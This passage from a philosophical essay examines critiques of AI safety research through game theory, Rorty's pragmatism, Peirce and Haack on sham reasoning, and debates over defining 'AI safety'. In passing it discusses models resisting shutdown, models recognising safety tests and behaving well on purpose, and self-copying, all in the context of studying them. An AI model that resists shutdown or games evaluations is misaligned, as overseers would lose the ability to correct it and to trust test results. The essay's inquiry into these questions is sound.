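A company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and each gets 0, although each would have got 30 if both had paused. Their leaders can know the exact danger, agree about it and warn the public sincerely without changing which choice is better for each company. A critic who corrected all their illusions would therefore not slow them down, but a fine of more than 40 for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. This is consistent with what Anthropic says about its pause promise. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

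Beliefs about the rival matter again if the leaders care more about a catastrophe. Suppose each company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 500. If the rival pauses, pausing is now worth 20 and continuing only 10. If the rival continues, pausing is worth −80 and continuing −50. Each company now does best by matching the other, so it should pause only if it thinks the rival is more than 75 percent likely to pause. If each leader put that chance at 60 percent, both would continue, even if both would have paused had they trusted each other. Overestimating a rival's recklessness, which is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, could therefore cause a race that neither company wants.

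Critical theorists can accept some of Sankaran's point. Haslanger herself says that people often go along with practices they abhor because they have no better option. Rossi argues that the study of ideology would be useful even if force and competition alone kept a social order stable, because tracing who can spread a belief reveals who has power. But someone who wants AI companies to behave differently needs to know whether to change their leaders' beliefs or their incentives.

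Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence on whether only competition holds it back. Its promise to do more when rivals do the same fits that explanation. The weak emergency powers in its draft bill fit less well, unless Anthropic kept them weak because it feared a hostile president. If Anthropic opposed a law that also bound its foreign rivals and protected companies from political abuse, it could no longer blame competition for its refusal to bind itself.

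## What does pragmatism offer, and can a critic keep the vocabulary of the debate?

If competition keeps AI companies racing, someone has to work out an arrangement that would let them stop. The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought intellectuals should spend more time on such proposals and much less on exposing ideology. He was a pragmatist, and pragmatists judge ideas by their effects on inquiry and action. Rorty was writing about feminists who wanted to expose the ideology behind male dominance, but his argument applies equally to people who want to do the same with AI safety research.

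### Rorty's case against unmasking

In *Feminism, Ideology, and Deconstruction* (1993), Rorty starts from a definition by the Marxist critic Terry Eagleton, for whom ideological beliefs help to justify a ruling group's interests by distorting or concealing things. Rorty objects to the word "distorting":

- A critic who calls a belief distorted supposes that something stands between people and the world and gives them a false picture of it.
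- To know that the picture is false, she would have to compare it with the world as it really is.
- Pragmatists deny that anyone can do this. People can only compare one description with another and keep the one that serves their purposes better.
- She should therefore stop claiming that her own view is scientific and her opponents' view is distorted.

Rorty also doubts that unmasking changes much. People often defend an oppressive practice as a necessary evil, and the best reply is to show how a specific change in institutions would end it. Opponents of slavery could do this because anyone could picture a country without slaves. Rorty compares politics to science, where researchers put up with the failures of an old theory until someone offers a new one. He calls the critique of ideology "mopping-up" and expects even immanent critique to achieve little without an alternative.

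People who believe that careful companies must keep building AI, because reckless ones would otherwise get ahead, see the race as a necessary evil. A critic could spend years showing that this belief suits Anthropic. If she followed Rorty, she would instead draft an agreement that let each company check whether its rivals had slowed down. If the agreement would work, the race isn't necessary, whatever motives people had for believing it was. Similarly, a critic who dislikes Anthropic's plan to pay its own evaluators could propose that a government agency choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

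This advice doesn't depend on Rorty's view of truth, since someone who thinks beliefs can match reality may also think that alternatives persuade people better than exposure does. But exposure sometimes has to come first, because lawmakers who think a company's evaluators are independent have no reason to look for others. Whether an agency's evaluators would find more dangers than the company's is a question of fact.

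### What is wrong with propaganda?

Rorty had gone further in a lecture, *Feminism and Pragmatism* (1990). He argued that moral progress comes from new descriptions that change how people react, and that people should stop talking about seeing moral reality with less distortion. He thought some injustices are hard even to state in existing language. One example, which he took from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, was a court decision that allowed employers to exclude women from work as prison guards because women were so vulnerable to rape. The court treated that vulnerability as a fixed fact about women and never asked whether the conditions behind it could change.

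Rorty admits that new descriptions can also make atrocities acceptable. He points out that under the Nazis it did not sound crazy to describe the destruction of minorities as a purification of Europe. He rejects that description, but he doesn't think that anything outside a group's own standpoint makes its moral claims true.

The philosopher Sabina Lovibond, whom Rorty had criticised in the lecture, replied in 1992. She notes that he admits pragmatism is as useful to fascists as to liberals. Rorty lets people go on using the word "true", and he even agrees that "slavery is absolutely wrong" has always been true. Lovibond's best point is that he nonetheless drops what she considers central to the word, the expectation that other people could eventually come to agree through discussion rather than force or emotional manipulation.

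Catherine Wilson, one of two philosophers who answered Rorty in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, argues in *Replies to Richard Rorty's 'Feminism and Pragmatism'* (1992) that his scorn for analyses that demystify society leaves him "blind on one side". She warns that feminists who give up their ideas of truth and justice in exchange for his philosophy may get nothing in return. The activist Michael Albert applies the objection to history in ZNetwork's *Society's Pliers*. Rorty had written that accounts of a nation's past aim to forge a moral identity, not to be accurate. Albert asks why historians can't do both, and says that stories that give up on objectivity are useful only as propaganda or manipulation.

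Rorty can say that the consulting firm's personnel department, whose accurate figures cover only the people who won promotion, serves the managers' purposes and not the recruits'. But a trade union could reply with a leaflet that lists only hard workers whom the firm passed over. The leaflet would be meant to help the recruits, yet it would mislead them just as badly. Rorty might answer that misled recruits make choices they later regret. To say which choices they would regret, however, he has to know what usually happens to people who work hard at the firm.

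The recruits can find this out from the complete personnel records, without a view of reality as it is in itself. A selection distorts the records if it leads people to conclusions that the whole set would not support, and anyone with access to the whole set can check that. Rorty's argument therefore counts against critics who claim to have escaped every human standpoint, but it doesn't affect the everyday meaning of "distortion". A critic can use the word in that sense to describe a newspaper that quotes only the most frightened AI researchers.

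### Peirce and sham reasoning

The philosopher Susan Haack, a defender of the older pragmatism of Charles Peirce, set the two men against each other in an imaginary conversation. In an excerpt from Haack (1997), Rorty's character says that inquiry has no constraints "save conversational ones". Peirce's character replies with a line from *The Fixation of Belief*, an essay of 1877 in which he compared four ways of settling what to believe:

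- **Tenacity:** a person avoids anything that might change his mind. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it altered his opinion on free trade.
- **Authority:** an institution teaches the approved opinions and punishes people who express others.
- **The a priori method:** people adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce thought that opinions formed this way follow fashion, as taste does.
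- **Science:** people let their beliefs depend on something "upon which our thinking has no effect".

Peirce thought that tenacity, authority and the a priori method would all eventually fail, because people notice that others believe differently and that they might too if they had grown up elsewhere. He expected his readers to feel real doubt once they saw that something other than the facts had determined a belief, and debunking arguments rely on the same idea. He also claimed that science is the only one of the four methods that a person can practise wrongly. A man who avoids newspapers to protect his opinions succeeds as long as he keeps them, but a chemist can follow her own judgement and still get a result that proves her wrong.

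The case for AI risk is partly a priori. Long before there were machines to test, people reasoned that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to preserve itself. Peirce's standard favours the parts of the argument that experiments can now test, such as whether a model tries to prevent its own shutdown. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so believers and sceptics can hold their views about it for decades without anything correcting them.

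In a later passage, reprinted in the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), Peirce described people who check where a method will lead before they agree to use it, so that "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". He called this sham reasoning and blamed it on mixing inquiry with questions of conduct. AI safety researchers and their critics both risk it, because they study a question while campaigning over what governments should do about it.

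In *Serious Philosophy* (2016), Haack distinguishes sham reasoning from fake reasoning. A sham reasoner looks for support for a conclusion that nothing will make him give up. A fake reasoner argues for a conclusion to help his career and doesn't care whether it is true. A genuine inquirer looks for all the relevant evidence, judges it as fairly as he can and drops his conclusion if it turns out to be wrong. Haack adds that most people have mixed motives, so the difference is one of degree. Sham reasoning doesn't make a conclusion false, since if two sham reasoners contradict each other, one of them is right.

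### Judging inquirers by their conduct

Using Haack's account, critics can ask whether a researcher would accept a contrary result, and then look at what she does when she gets one. They don't have to know whether money, fear or loyalty made her stubborn.

Suppose a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of appearing to resist shutdown in any one version of a test, and the versions are independent. A researcher who tries 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If she publishes only that result, she has made a case for a conclusion she had already chosen. A company could do the same with a dangerous model that appears safe 5 percent of the time, by publishing only the test it passed. In both cases, readers would learn more from a list of all the tests the researchers ran than from a questionnaire about their motives.

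People's responses to unwelcome results are also revealing. When a model passes a safety test, a worried researcher may reply that it recognised the test and behaved well on purpose. That can happen, so the reply isn't a sign of bad faith. But she should be able to say what result would reassure her, such as good behaviour in a test the model could not recognise. If she counts every failure as proof of danger and every pass as proof of deception, no test can change her mind. A sceptic who dismisses every failure as the product of an artificial scenario has the same problem, unless he can describe a scenario he would accept as realistic.

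Haack doesn't always meet her own standard. In the same essay she dismisses feminist philosophy, experimental philosophy and several other movements as fashions that encourage sham reasoning, and says that philosophers who advance wild theses "presumably hope" to become famous. She reports no conduct that would show this. She diagnoses the interests of a large group of people based on her low opinion of their conclusions.

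The test also works better on people than on whole fields, because selective funding can make a literature one-sided even if every researcher is a genuine inquirer. A critic would then have to ask whether the donor has ever paid for a study that might show her main worry is mistaken, and what she did with the results.

Haack thinks the weak need these standards as much as anyone. She calls honest, thorough inquiry the best defence against racist and sexist stereotypes (Haack 1995). A woman who says that an algorithm wrongly rejected her job application can hope to prove it only if somebody will look at the evidence and accept what it shows.

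### An alternative to alignment

The most developed pragmatist criticism of AI safety research comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, takes its title from Rorty, who said moral progress is more like sewing a quilt than getting a clearer view of something true and deep.

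Leibo and colleagues argue that much thinking about alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs, values and plans. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal treats present disagreements as errors that better thinking would remove. Leibo and colleagues think many disagreements are permanent and that societies hold together anyway because people have courts, traffic laws, parliaments and habits of compromise.

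Their alternative is to design AI systems that behave appropriately in a particular setting. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers would be unacceptable from one that answers a company's technical support line. They recommend four principles:

- Give systems more information about the setting they are working in.
- Let each community shape the rules for the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
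- Keep updating systems as norms change.
- Divide authority over them among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

Leibo and colleagues follow Rorty's advice closely, describing another way of working and spending almost no time on who gains from the present one. They take extinction seriously too, but point out that "prevent human extinction" becomes controversial as soon as anyone asks who should give up what for it. They expect AI systems and people to seek power, and would rather build institutions that stop any of them from getting too much than rely on perfecting each system's goals.

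Many alignment researchers would deny that they hold the axiom. One of their central ideas is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not come to share human values. They can say the same of people, who may reason perfectly and still want different things. On this reading, an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would act where people's considered wishes agree, and they may not agree about much. He has also written that he would regard alignment as solved if a powerful AI left any survivors, and people can want humanity to survive without sharing a moral philosophy.

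This is a good reply to the claim that the field expects everyone's values to converge, but somebody still has to decide which wishes people would agree on. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't easily tell which of their own culture's rules everyone needs and which are local habits. A team of engineers in California might therefore mistake its own customs for humanity's considered wishes.

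The axiom also combines convergence on values and on facts, and Leibo and colleagues are sceptical of both. Their case is much weaker for facts. Communities may reasonably want different jokes from a chatbot, but whether a model can copy itself to another computer doesn't depend on local custom. Peirce thought that people who investigated such a question long enough would reach the same answer. The dispute over extinction is mostly factual, since Koçak and colleagues found that few of its root disagreements concerned values. A patchwork of communities with different norms would not establish how likely a catastrophe is, though it might help people who disagree about the odds agree on rules.

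Google sells AI to many kinds of customer and would profit from a world of customised systems, but pointing this out is no better as an argument than claiming that Anthropic profits from fear. A fairer test would give some communities customised systems and others a standard one, then compare complaints, conflicts and harm to outsiders.

### Replacing a word or revising it

Leibo and colleagues prefer "context-inappropriate behavior" to "misalignment." Others want to keep the field's words but change what they cover. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain the problems with the existing words. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it implies that an arrest caused by a biased police program is not a safety failure. "Alignment" can be a euphemism when an automated system ruins someone's credit score. The word also leaves open whether a system should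 follow people's goals, interests or stated preferences, and which people's.

Rorty valued new language because replacing a word can help people notice something they had overlooked. But the new word can also be a euphemism. "Context-inappropriate behaviour" would be far too mild a term for an AI system taking over a country's power grid, and a researcher who fears such an event would struggle to express her fear in the new vocabulary. She would probably keep the old word, and the two sides would then have more trouble understanding each other.

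Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the best case for revision. They use a method called conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what a concept is for and which version of it would do the job best. They compare three ways to define the field:

| Conception | What counts as AI safety research |
|---|---|
| **Safety** | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems |
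| **Catastrophic** | Only or mainly research on catastrophic harm from future systems |
| **Engineering** | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in the field often say they accept the broad Safety Conception but act on a narrower one. Their criticism therefore starts from a definition that many safety researchers already accept. They then ask which conception best explains why existing projects belong together, and which would do most to reduce harm.

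Their argument about existing projects is strong. Much technical work concerns today's models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because its training data contained both. Silva's count of conference papers supports their argument, since very few of the safety papers dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. A definition of AI safety limited to catastrophe would exclude much of the field's work.

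Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing. They imagine a research community that follows the broad definition and chooses projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. Such a community would do better than one that ignored some kinds of harm, but adopting the definition doesn't make people choose projects that way. A company could use it to count an ordinary profanity filter as safety work while cutting its research on loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about the opposite abuse, in which a company talks about future catastrophes to resist effective rules today. Either could happen, so a critic would have to look at budgets as well as definitions.

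They also answer the objection that research on catastrophes would lose support. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still be funded wherever it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it often wouldn't. That suspicion is a judgement about the size of the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent could accept their definition and still think that research on catastrophes would usually prevent more harm.

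The case for broadening "AI safety" doesn't extend to "existential risk". Kamala Harris stretched that term when she applied it to an abusive partner's deepfakes. Her point was fair, but if forecasters adopted her usage, nobody could tell whether an estimate of existential risk referred to the end of humanity or to the ruin of one person's life. A critic can argue that deepfakes should count as a safety problem and still keep the narrow meaning of "existential risk".

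### An accusation restated as a fair question

Bristow and colleagues collect several accusations, including one that attributes concern about extinction to privilege. Critics say rich people worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first. A donor who hears this will probably feel insulted and reply that she cares about everyone. The critic could instead ask about her choices.

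Suppose the donor has $10 million. She could spend it on preventing extinction, which would remove one millionth of the risk, or on faulty medical software, which would prevent 100 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first option prevents an average of 1,600 deaths if the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the concerned group's final median estimate in the 2023 forecasting project. It prevents only about 10 if the risk is 0.12 percent, the sceptical group's final median. The two options are equally good at a risk of 1.25 percent, so if the donor counts only people alive today, her choice to spend the money on preventing extinction makes sense only if she thinks the risk is higher than that.

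| Subject | A question the donor could accept | An answer that should trouble her |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities** | How large must the risk be for your choice to make sense, and why do you think it is that large? | It must exceed 1.25 percent, and she has no argument that it does. |
| **Omitted harms** | Which present harms did you leave out of the comparison, and how many people suffer them? | She left out most of them because nobody had counted the victims. |
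| **Funding** | Do you fund equally good proposals on both subjects at the same rate? | She funds 60 percent of the good ones on extinction and 10 percent of the good ones on present harms, and can't say why. |

She might answer with evidence that her money would remove far more than a millionth of the risk, or point out that governments already pay for research on medical software. The questions are fair partly because answers like these might force the critic to withdraw.

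The restated version leaves out the explanation for the mistake. The donor could correct her budget without anyone learning whether her comfortable life caused the mistake, and the same cause may lead her to make another one elsewhere. The restated version also leaves out the accusation of injustice. A man who lost his welfare benefits through a program's error may want an apology and his money back, and a larger share of a research budget gives him neither.

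The new questions also rest on some of the donor's assumptions. The court in MacKinnon's example could have answered a clear question about whether prison work was too dangerous for women without asking why it was dangerous. Similarly, people discussing how to divide $10 million take for granted that companies will keep releasing AI systems and that donors will pay to limit the damage. A critic who wants to challenge that arrangement has to describe a different one, such as a law that makes companies prove a medical program is safe before they sell it.

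It still makes sense to begin with the fair questions, because the donor's answers are evidence about the original accusation. If she names a threshold, learns that the risk is probably below it and moves her money, she was not defending a conclusion fixed in advance. If she keeps the same budget and finds a new threshold every time the evidence goes against her, her own answers give the critic good grounds to call it sham reasoning.
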